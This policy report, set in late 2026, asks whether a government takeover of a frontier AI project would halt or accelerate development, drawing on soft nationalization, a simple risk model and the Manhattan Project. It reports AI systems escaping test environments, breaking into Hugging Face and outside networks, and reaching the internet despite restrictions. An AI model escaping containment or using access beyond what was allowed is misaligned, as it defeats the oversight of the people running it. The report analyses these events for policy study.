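# Whether a government takeover of a leading AI project would halt it or speed it up

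## What a takeover, a halt and a race are

In a government takeover of an AI project, a state gains the power to direct the work of a private organization that builds AI systems. Governments have taken over railways, banks and arms factories, usually to keep them running. For AI, the purpose is often the opposite. Some people who fear that a company will lose control of its most capable systems want the state to step in and stop the work. Critics argue that officials who control a working project will have strong reasons to continue it, in secret and in competition with foreign rivals, as happened with the atomic bomb.

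Suppose a company has handed most of its research to its own AI systems. Thousands of copies of its latest model write code, run experiments and design the next model, while the human staff mostly read summaries of the work. Some of the copies have broken into outside computer networks, and the company cannot explain why. Officials in Washington conclude that the company has lost control of its AI systems. Federal agents enter the offices and data centers, the managers hand over their credentials, and by evening the officials control every computer in the project. They can then shut the computers down or let the research continue under their own supervision.

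No real company has gone as far as the one in this story, but AI development is moving in that direction. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, review its internal data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

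### Frontier projects, weights and automated research

A *frontier AI project* is an organization that trains AI systems that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic are examples. Google, a much larger company, also runs one. Training begins with a network of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, the first stage, computers feed the network enormous amounts of text and adjust the numbers until it predicts the text well. In *reinforcement learning*, the network attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and the computers adjust the numbers to make success more likely. The resulting numbers are the *model weights*.

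Anyone who copies an AI system's weights can run it with enough chips. So a government can occupy every building a project owns and still not hold the only copy. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

*Automated AI research* is AI research that AI systems do themselves. If each improved system is also a better researcher, it can improve its successor faster. Writers on AI call this acceleration an *intelligence explosion*, and they fear it would lead to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. He wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using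 a new model to develop the next one.

An order against training alone would not stop a finished model from designing experiments, because that only requires running the model, as answering a customer does. The automated researchers could keep working and would have new designs ready when the order lapsed.

### Control and ownership

A *takeover* is any act by which a government gains the power to direct a private AI project's work, with or without owning it. A *nationalization* is a takeover in which the state also becomes the owner. A government that appoints a project's managers and approves its training runs has taken the project over even if private investors keep every share.

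*Soft nationalization*, a term that entered the AI debate in 2024, means growing state control through contracts, security rules, equity stakes and vetoes, without full ownership. The reasoning is that the US government wants only certain kinds of control over AI, chiefly over cyber operations, weapons and whatever might reach China, and can get them without buying the labs. Officials can monitor or manage a lab's daily operations, limit its computing power, vet its staff and customers, restrict what it publishes, dictate its cybersecurity, or take shares. On this account, the government adds controls gradually, as events alarm officials, and turns to full nationalization last.

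Outright government ownership faces two obstacles. American policymakers have for decades preferred private competition in technology, and several frontier projects are part of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose shareholders would fight a seizure in court. The second obstacle has grown since 2024. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so a government that wanted the company would now face many more owners.

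Sceptics of the framework answer that these obstacles would hold only in normal times. They argue that a government that believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would find the money and the legal theory it needed, and would end up with nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. Defenders reply that officials do not move from ordinary regulation to seizure in a couple of months, and will try milder measures during the years in which their alarm grows. Events so far fit this reply, since a summer of break-ins by AI systems in 2026 led to a voluntary accord and a task force. But nobody in office yet seems to be as alarmed as the sceptics' argument assumes, so it remains untested.

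The framework's proponents expect that the United States will not choose to slow frontier AI unless an international agreement also binds rivals such as China. If they are right, the government could gradually gain considerable power over AI projects but use little of it to stop them.

A takeover can give the state two kinds of power. *Operating authority* is the legal power to run a project, including setting its goals, spending its money and using its systems. *Halt authority* is the legal power to order that a project's dangerous work stop, and to keep it stopped. A chief executive ordinarily has both. A building inspector has only halt authority, since he or she can close a site but cannot direct the construction. Every takeover gives the state some operating authority, because taking over a project means gaining the power to direct its work. A takeover normally gives the state halt authority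 too, though the state need not use it.

### Halts, pauses and wind-downs

A *halt* is an enforced stop, with no set end date, to training and research that would make AI systems more capable. The people subject to it cannot decide to end it. A *pause* is weaker, because either the project chooses to stop and decides when to restart, or the stop has an end date from the beginning.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the first pause on August 18, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the September pause as the company's second in three months. OpenAI paused that time because a model in training had reached an outside chatbot, though it was supposed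 to have no internet access.

Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models on October 1. The halt lasted eleven days, according to Cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*, so it began about September 20. Before the restart, OpenAI had AI agents attack its training infrastructure. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, a few services had kept connections open for tasks such as logging, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them. The frontier models now train offline, on stored copies of web content.

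This stop was serious and broad, but OpenAI alone called it, judged the repairs and ordered the restart. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. An outside body with the authority to order a halt could have asked for their findings before the restart.

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 has the same structure. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect its weights better and to improve the model's *alignment*, or how well its behavior fits human values and intent. Amodei added that the delay would run longer if the company was not satisfied by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. It concedes that Anthropic also disclosed a delay to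 investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it accepts that something moved. The remaining objection is about enforcement, since nobody would have the power to object if Anthropic resumed early, and perhaps nobody would know.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants a law that would let the government block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would let the government order a halt without taking over the project.

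A *wind-down* goes further than a halt. Those in charge close the project in an orderly way, reassigning the staff and computers and securing or destroying the data and models. A halt alone leaves the weights, the chips and the people who know how to use them in place, so a restart needs little more than an order. Financial law already distinguishes receivership, in which an official closes a failed firm and disposes of its assets, from conservatorship, in which an official tries to restore a troubled firm to health.

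### Races

In a *race*, developers set their pace out of fear that a rival will get there first. The word describes their motive, so a company can slow down and still be in a race if its lead is large enough to absorb the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He judges the delay by how much of the lead it uses up.

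The same holds for plans much more cautious than his. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to press on, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. This would be about the slowest race one could design, but its speed would still depend on China's.

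Amodei uses "race" in another sense. In his "Race to the Top", companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, and that its example draws other companies into both contests. Only the contest for capability counts as a race in this report.

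### Four hard cases

**A minority equity stake.** At the start of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a public fund hold 50 percent of the big AI companies. Asked about government stakes later that week, President Trump said "We'll look into that", according to a Reuters column. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By then, officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about voluntarily ceding shares. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions a reported figure of 5 percent for OpenAI.

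Whether a government stake in an AI company amounts to a takeover depends more on the rights attached to the stake than on its size. A five percent stake without votes is not a takeover, because the government would share in the profits but direct nothing. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, contrasts such nonvoting shares with golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. A golden share could give the government authority to halt the project while the managers kept running the company. With half of the shares and full votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority, and it would normally need only one friendly shareholder to choose the board.

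Kalash argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, but he counts subsidies, procurement and export controls as nationalization. Most of what he describes is soft nationalization at an early stage. More usefully, he warns that officials may hesitate to investigate an AI company, or to force remedies on it, once the government is one of its shareholders. The US government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel rose from about $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, according to the Reuters column. If the state held such a stake in an AI company, an official who ordered a halt there would cost the public money, at least on paper.

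A **compelled defense contract** is a government order for a project to serve the military on the government's terms, an issue similar to the one in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. If the order covers only a finished model, the government becomes a customer the company cannot refuse. It can use a system, which is one part of operating authority, but the company still decides what to build. If the order tells the project to train a new model for military purposes ahead of its other work, the government is directing the work, and that is a takeover even though ownership hasn't changed. Neither kind of order can be a halt, because both require the project to continue.

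Officials can use halt authority to stop one training run, but that doesn't halt the project. The company can start another run on the same computers the next morning, and its existing models can continue their research in the meantime. OpenAI's own pause in September covered more than the run that had gone wrong. A single order isn't a takeover either, since the company still chooses what to do instead. A long series of such orders is harder to classify, because officials who can refuse every run until the design suits them are in effect choosing the design.

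**A seizure that keeps all staff at work** is a takeover, and if the state also becomes the owner, it is a nationalization. It is also a halt if nobody is training or designing more capable systems, even if the staff are busy guarding the weights, finding out what went wrong and repairing the data centers' security. If development of such systems continues because officials fear that China will otherwise build them first, the seizure has produced a state-run race. Outsiders would have trouble telling a halt from a race, because the same people would be entering the same buildings in either case.

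### The position in December 2026

No government had seized a frontier AI project by early December 2026. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it does not give the government authority to operate or halt a project.

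On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to deliver recommendations. The deadline is February 1, 2027 if the 120 days run from that announcement, as MeriTalk (2026) reports, or February 12 if they run from the adoption of the charter on October 15, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to the White House, new laws or rules were not discussed.

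Clayton's main concern so far has been how companies report incidents. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter also requires the group to examine whether the law should make such reports mandatory, and the group's own report must cover the possible harm from excessive regulation. Clayton told an interviewer that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that he did not want to hold developers back.

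The task force met the six signatories again on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Each is also to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date. This gives the accord's critics the specific dates they had lacked, but the steps all concern how companies monitor themselves, and none sets a condition under which training must stop.

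Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. The report also describes a memo in which OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

Any binding version would have to come from Congress, whose makeup changed in the November elections. Wiblin gives the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Wiblin's count, that would require at least 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He sees some signs of majorities that large for mandatory incident reporting and for "kill switches", but none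 yet for rules strong enough to slow the companies down. He thinks changing that would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in, after which the public might want the government to interfere with AI companies for its own sake.

Calls for nationalization have moved from policy circles into journalism. In June, the R Street Institute attacked the idea in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the ground that every major technological revolution brings out demands for central political control. On October 30, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), for the news site Zeteo. He writes that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". This objection is to who holds the technology, so a government could fully meet it by taking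 the companies from their owners and letting every training run continue.

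## The argument that a seizure meant to stop AI would speed it up

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies without paying for them. Congress passed that law in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let presidents put military orders ahead of civilian ones and expand defense production, not to close businesses.

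People who want a seizure in order to stop AI have a different aim from Ackerman's, but they would depend on the same officials and perhaps on the same law. Critics argue that they would get the reverse of what they want. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever seizes a frontier AI project inherits a working one.
2. Officials gain more from running the project than from closing it.
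3. The state can run the project at least as fast as its owners did.
4. Rival states respond to the seizure in ways that make stopping harder.
5. Secrecy removes the outside checks on the project.
6. Neither dissent among the staff nor the ordinary ways of cancelling a government program would stop it.

The argument fails without premises 1 and 2. If the state doesn't get a working project, or if officials would rather close it than run it, the work stops and the other four premises don't matter. The claim about speed also needs premise 3, which is slightly too weak because a state that only matched the owners' pace would fail to stop AI without speeding it up. The seizure speeds up AI only if the state works faster than the owners did or rival states speed up in response.

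The premises about rivals, secrecy and dissent strengthen the conclusion because, if all three are true, a project that officials kept running for a few months after a seizure would probably run for years. Officials might still restart the work if all three were false, but Congress or the public could find out and end it.

By assumption, the officials who order the seizure want the work to stop, so Premise 2 requires that something change their minds or replace them. Most likely, different people would take charge. A president can order a seizure in a day, but some department then has to manage the project, and that department's budget and standing come to depend on the project. The economist Alfred Kahn described a mild form of this in 1971, in a passage that R Street quotes. He wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is always under pressure to protect the health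 of the companies it regulates. The usual precedent for the stronger form is the Manhattan Project, which continued after the original reason for it no longer applied.

The motives may also be mixed from the start. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* asks what would lead a government to decide that a lab is "too important to remain under private control". An official who thinks the lab is important will want to keep it working, while one who thinks it is dangerous may not, and a seizure could need the support of both.

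### What the state would inherit

A frontier project consists of model weights, code, training methods, data, chips, contracts and people, and the state can't take over all of these in the same way. Officials can take the weights, code and records by taking the drives, but the researchers can resign. Many of the chips belong to cloud companies that rent them out, so the state would also have to take over the leases.

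Losing the researchers matters less as AI does more of their work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that employees of frontier labs said AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025, and that they expected that share to reach three quarters by the end of the year. Writing code is only part of research, but once a company has handed most of its research to AI, officials who control the weights and chips control most of its workforce, even if the researchers leave.

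*Soft Nationalization*, the essay that set out the idea of gradual state control, gives a reason to doubt premise 1. It calls comparisons with the Manhattan Project unrealistic because frontier AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. A seized company would still need chips, electricity and money from firms the government had not seized, and investors might stop funding it. This dependence makes the inheritance less secure over several years, but does little to prevent officials from running the existing models on the existing chips the week after a seizure.

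Harris and Harris believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that parts made in China leave the data centers open to surveillance and sabotage. They want any national project to have a new data center with security designed in from the start. Officials who agreed with them would take over a working project they did not trust, and they might shut it down for a time while they built a more secure data center.

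The argument would fail if officials destroyed the project as they seized it, but wiping the weights would not be enough. The people who trained the model could probably use the remaining code, data and chips to produce a similar one within months. To make premise 1 false, officials would also have to destroy the training methods, disperse the staff and put the chips to other uses, which amounts to a rapid wind-down.

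Immediate destruction would deprive investigators of the model whose behavior they needed to explain. Any stolen copy would also survive, so an official who believed Harris and Harris would expect to destroy the American copy and leave China's. These are strong reasons for officials to delay the destruction once they control the project, and the outcome then depends on premise 2 again. Immediate destruction defeats the argument only if the seizure order requires it and the people who carry it out never gain the power to run the project.

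A milder option is to seal the project, with officials switching off the computers, encrypting the weights and dividing the keys among several people. The state would still have inherited a working project, so premise 1 would remain true, but restarting it would take longer and require more people to agree. How much that helps depends on whether the keyholders answer to the officials who want to restart it.

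### What supporters and opponents of a state project expect

The best-known supporters of a state project want it to build superintelligence. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a startup cannot protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the labs might merge more or less voluntarily under defense contracts, without formal nationalization, and that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

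Aschenbrenner does think that a state project could slow down when it mattered. He fears that competition could push every private lab to race through an intelligence explosion. He writes that the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which private labs could do only by coordinating. He imagines the leaders of a state project considering a three-month delay to the next training run after safety tests give ambiguous results. Intelligence reports then indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what the leaders should do, and he isn't confident that a government would handle the situation competently. Even if they chose to delay, they would still be racing China, and new intelligence could lead them to cut the delay short.

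Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They accept that superintelligence may be impossible to control and say this should be a huge factor in national strategy. But they want the project to balance caution against "an imperative for speed", because they consider Chinese labs genuine contenders. They also want it to disrupt adversaries' projects and put new capabilities quickly into offensive use. A project built on this plan would have other parts of the government waiting to use its next system.

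One of their interviews supports premise 2. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, told them that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, there would be "a significant appetite to shut this all down". According to a footnote, he meant moving the most sensitive research out of the insecure companies. This is only one remark, but it suggests that a security official can easily say "shut down" when he means "relocate".

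Adam Thierer, who wrote R Street's attack on nationalization, expects state control to slow AI down. He argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, companies would spend their effort on pleasing them, and innovation would stagnate. If he is right, premise 3 is false. But he also writes that bureaucracies excel at preserving existing structures, and he points out that the Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. On this view, state-run AI would be slow but hard to shut down, which might suit people who want more time for safety research but not those who want a halt.

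In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which might become "the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as a reminder that the United States is not always a force for good. He wants private development, prudent military procurement, and some of the anti-war movement's suspicion of the state. His concern would apply even if a takeover slowed AI down, because it is about what a government might do with the systems it already had.

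### The case that a takeover would make stopping easier

The opposing argument begins with the faults of the private race. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what corporations such as Google and Meta would do with AI. Both companies then became huge corporations that guard their investors' interests. A state project would not need a new model to justify its share price or win back customers. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman has long thought that it might be better for a government to build *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

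*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* adds that governments typically have more patience than corporations. It also warns that state control would probably replace a race between companies with a worse one between governments with a history of distrust and sometimes war. So ending commercial pressure would make a halt more likely only if military pressure didn't take its place.

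A single owner should also be easier to stop than several. Suppose that three companies each have an even chance of agreeing to stop, and that each decides independently. All three will stop only one time in eight, whereas a single owner with the same even chance will stop half the time. Real companies watch each other, and each might be willing to stop if the others did, but none wants to go first. A single owner doesn't have that problem. *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously* describes nationalization as appealing for this reason, since disaster could come from a political failure to coordinate the arms race.

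This advantage appears only if the government takes over all of the leading projects. If it takes one, the number of developers stays the same, and a halt at the seized company gives the others a chance to catch up. A government could also stop three companies without owning them, by passing one law that applies to all three. Common ownership would help mainly with enforcement, because fewer owners would have a motive to cheat.

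Finally, officials answer to voters, unlike chief executives, so voters who wanted AI development to stop could elect a government that would stop a state project. Aschenbrenner makes the related argument that courts, laws and military norms have restrained governments for hundreds of years, while the AI labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. But voters can't object to work they don't know about, so this part of the case depends on premise 5 being false. It also assumes that voters would ask for a halt rather than victory over China.

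In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect a single project to reduce racing among Western developers. They think the reduction may be small, because regulation could also restrain several separate companies, and teams within one project can race each other. They also think a pause could become politically harder, because a government that centralized AI development to beat China would struggle to explain slowing down at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. Their best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad", mostly because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain.

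The point about politics could work in favor of a seizure meant to stop AI. A government that had announced an emergency stop would have told the public that the work was too dangerous to continue, so it would have to explain a restart unless it kept the restart secret.

### MIRI's national project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants an international halt to frontier AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and to control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves development to private companies, much as today. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries restrain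 each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. "Lock-in" means that a harmful order, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
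| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project and the private race are both rated high for loss of control. Moving from private development to a national project lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risks of war and lock-in. These ratings are the authors' judgments on a three-step scale, so two scenarios rated "high" could still differ considerably. More importantly, in their scenario the national project races from the start. The ratings therefore describe what would follow if premise 2 were true, and are not evidence of whether a government that seized a project to stop it would end up racing.

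Barnett and Scher also describe how a national project might lead to a halt. If it had absorbed the other American developers, a later stop would require less coordination. And if its leaders decided that their strategy was too dangerous, they could turn the project to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher leave as open research questions what warning signs should prompt this change, who should have the authority to order it, and how to give the project's leaders an incentive to change course when they may have to surrender power by doing so.

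Another part of the argument is that racing makes danger harder to notice, because noticing problems requires moving slowly. A government that seized a project after its AI systems had escaped control would know of the danger from the first day, but its leaders would still not want to give up what they had gained.

### The expected pace of development

A small model shows how much the argument has to prove. Let the pace of frontier AI development without a takeover be 1. Suppose that the takeover ends in a complete halt with probability *h*, and that otherwise the pace becomes *m* times what it would have been. A halt contributes nothing to the average, so

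expected pace = (1 − *h*) × *m*

The takeover speeds up development on average only if *m* exceeds 1 / (1 − *h*). With a 10 percent chance of a halt, *m* must exceed about 1.11. With a 40 percent chance, it must exceed about 1.67, so the state would have to be more than two thirds faster than the private companies. With a 50 percent chance, it must exceed 2.

Premise 3 is only that the state could be at least as fast as the private project, meaning *m* is at least 1. Unless a halt is impossible, this does not show that a takeover speeds AI up on average. If the state matches the private pace and the chance of a halt is 40 percent, the expected pace falls to 0.6 times the private pace. Critics must also show that a halt is very unlikely or that the state would be much faster.

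But the average pace can mislead, because a takeover would either stop development or speed it up, and most of the danger lies in the second case. If a takeover has a 40 percent chance of halting development and otherwise produces a state project one and a half times as fast as the private race, the expected pace is 0.9 times that of the private race. If the private race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and the faster project doubles that to 20 percent because it leaves less time for safety work, the overall risk with the takeover is 60 percent of 20 percent, or 12 percent, which is higher than without it even though development is slower on average.

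The result reverses if the private race is already very dangerous. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Even if a state race made catastrophe certain, the 40 percent chance of a halt would lower the overall risk to 60 percent. More generally, a takeover with a 40 percent chance of a halt cannot raise the risk if the private race is more than 60 percent likely to end in catastrophe. People who agree about how governments behave can therefore disagree about a seizure because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. These figures hold only if the halt lasts and removes the risk entirely, and they exclude any war the seizure might provoke.

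### The private race as the baseline

The model compares a takeover with the private race that would have continued without one. Barnett and Scher think the default course will probably end in catastrophe, but they still reject a national project because they compare it with an international halt. That comparison is right for someone who can bring about such a halt, but for an official who can only seize a company or leave it alone, the alternative to seizure is the private race.

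That race is getting faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of improvement about doubled in a year. If the private pace would have doubled again in the year after a seizure, a state project that kept its inherited pace would by then be moving half as fast as the race it replaced. Critics would be wrong to say that the seizure had sped the project up, even though officials could truthfully say that they had not slowed it down.

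The calculation should also include the other companies. Suppose the government seizes one of three closely matched companies and halts it, while the other two continue at 90 percent of the earlier frontier pace. With a 40 percent chance of a halt, this outcome adds 0.36 to the expected pace. If the government continues the work instead, the frontier has to move only about 7 percent faster than before for the seizure to speed AI up on average, compared with 67 percent when a halt stopped everyone. Seizing a single company is therefore much more likely to backfire than a seizure that could stop everyone.

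The private race might also change. Davidson and Hadshar think it is feasible to regulate the worst effects of competition between Western companies, and if Congress did so, a state project would be compared with a slower private race. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and Aschenbrenner considers a state project inevitable. If they are right, a government that doesn't seize a company now to stop it may start a state project a few years later, with more capable systems and the declared purpose of winning.

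## What the Manhattan Project did once its first reason was gone

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, is the usual evidence for premise 2, that officials gain more from running a seized project than from closing it. The program began because scientists feared that Germany would get a bomb first. By the end of 1944, the officials in charge had strong evidence that Germany had no bomb and would not have one before the war ended, but they continued the program. People who cite the case infer that a government with a working AI project would also keep it running, whatever reason it had given for taking control.

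### The fear of a German bomb

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard prompted Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. The government did little for the next three years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts its spending in that period at about $15 million.

Alarm about a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory that worked on plutonium, wrote in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the memo on his blog Restricted Data, thinks the fear was genuine. He adds that Compton had no access to intelligence on Germany, and that the warning helped the program Compton wanted to accelerate.

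That year Roosevelt approved bringing in the Army Corps of Engineers to manage full-scale production, a step that Restricted Data describes as more important than the earlier approvals of research. General Leslie Groves took charge in September. The Army took over much of the work from a civilian research office in order to speed it up, and this was the closest the project came to a takeover. According to Ord, the government spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. On December 28, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for both uranium and plutonium.

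German officials had meanwhile judged that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could hardly spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. So the race that justified the American program was largely over by the time the Army joined it.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German program was going nowhere. The Americans took longer to be convinced. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept the conclusion as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that the United States *had been* in a serious race. Wellerstein points to the change of tense as a sign that Stimson was now using the German threat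 to justify the project's past work.

The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize laboratories, papers and physicists. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He later called the documents from Strasbourg "irrefutable", in a recollection that appears in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time he was less certain, according to Wellerstein, and Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and materials the following spring.

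Groves (1945) reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated April 23, that there no longer appeared to be any possibility of a German atomic bomb in this war. He also promised the first uranium bomb for about August 1. Germany surrendered on May 8. The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on July 16, in the Trinity test, and American crews bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9.

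Germany's defeat did not lead anyone to slow the work, but the evidence is mixed on whether the work sped up. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the design laboratory at Los Alamos, later recalled that his staff had never worked harder than in the months after the German surrender. Groves denied that he had accelerated anything, saying the work had been urgent from the start. Monthly spending fell from $69 million in May to $43 million in August, mostly, it seems, because the big plants were nearly complete. Los Alamos took only about 4 percent of the budget, so its staff could have worked faster without visibly affecting the total.

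### What the project had cost by then

Ord puts the cost of the American program up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about 0.75 percent of one year's gross domestic product. In 1944, the peak year, it took about 0.4 percent of national output. The total was large for one secret program but equaled only nine days of American war spending.

The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans. Because staff turnover was high, the total number who worked on the bomb was far larger, about half a million according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013).

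A reader of that article posted monthly spending figures from the project's official history. Comparing them with the intelligence on Germany shows how much of the money was still unspent at each point when officials might have stopped the project.

| Date | Judgment of the German program | Share of spending to August 1945 already made |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes it is going nowhere | 21% |
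| End of June 1944 | Stimson has put the race in the past tense | 46% |
| End of November 1944 | Goudsmit concludes that Germany has no bomb | 70% |
| End of April 1945 | Groves rules out a German bomb in this war | 88% |

An official who trusted the British in 1943 could have saved almost four fifths of the money by stopping the project. By the time of Goudsmit's report, stopping would have saved less than a third. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that buildings and equipment made up nearly three quarters of the cost up to the end of 1945. He concludes that the project built a system for producing weapons more than it built three individual bombs.

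Sunk costs need not explain why the Manhattan Project kept going. In November 1944, an official could have ignored everything already spent and still thought that another $530 million was a good price for a new kind of weapon in the middle of a war. Officials who seized an AI company would also come in late, after its owners had paid for the training runs and many of the chips.

### Why the work went on

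The simplest explanation is that the project had a new target. Groves went further in his April memorandum, writing that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". If he was right, the project never lost its military purpose, and it offers little evidence of what officials do when a program's purpose disappears.

Groves's claim that Japan was "always" the target has some support, but "always" is probably too strong. In May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project discussed the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a first target. But the next month Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime science office, told Roosevelt that the program's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany. Bush probably would not have said this if the target had been settled. Wellerstein also sees some signs that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany if he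 had had one in early 1945. Groves made his claim two weeks before Germany surrendered, when it was convenient for Japan to have been the target all along. In Wellerstein's account, the aim shifted gradually from deterring a German bomb to striking Japan, which had no such bomb.

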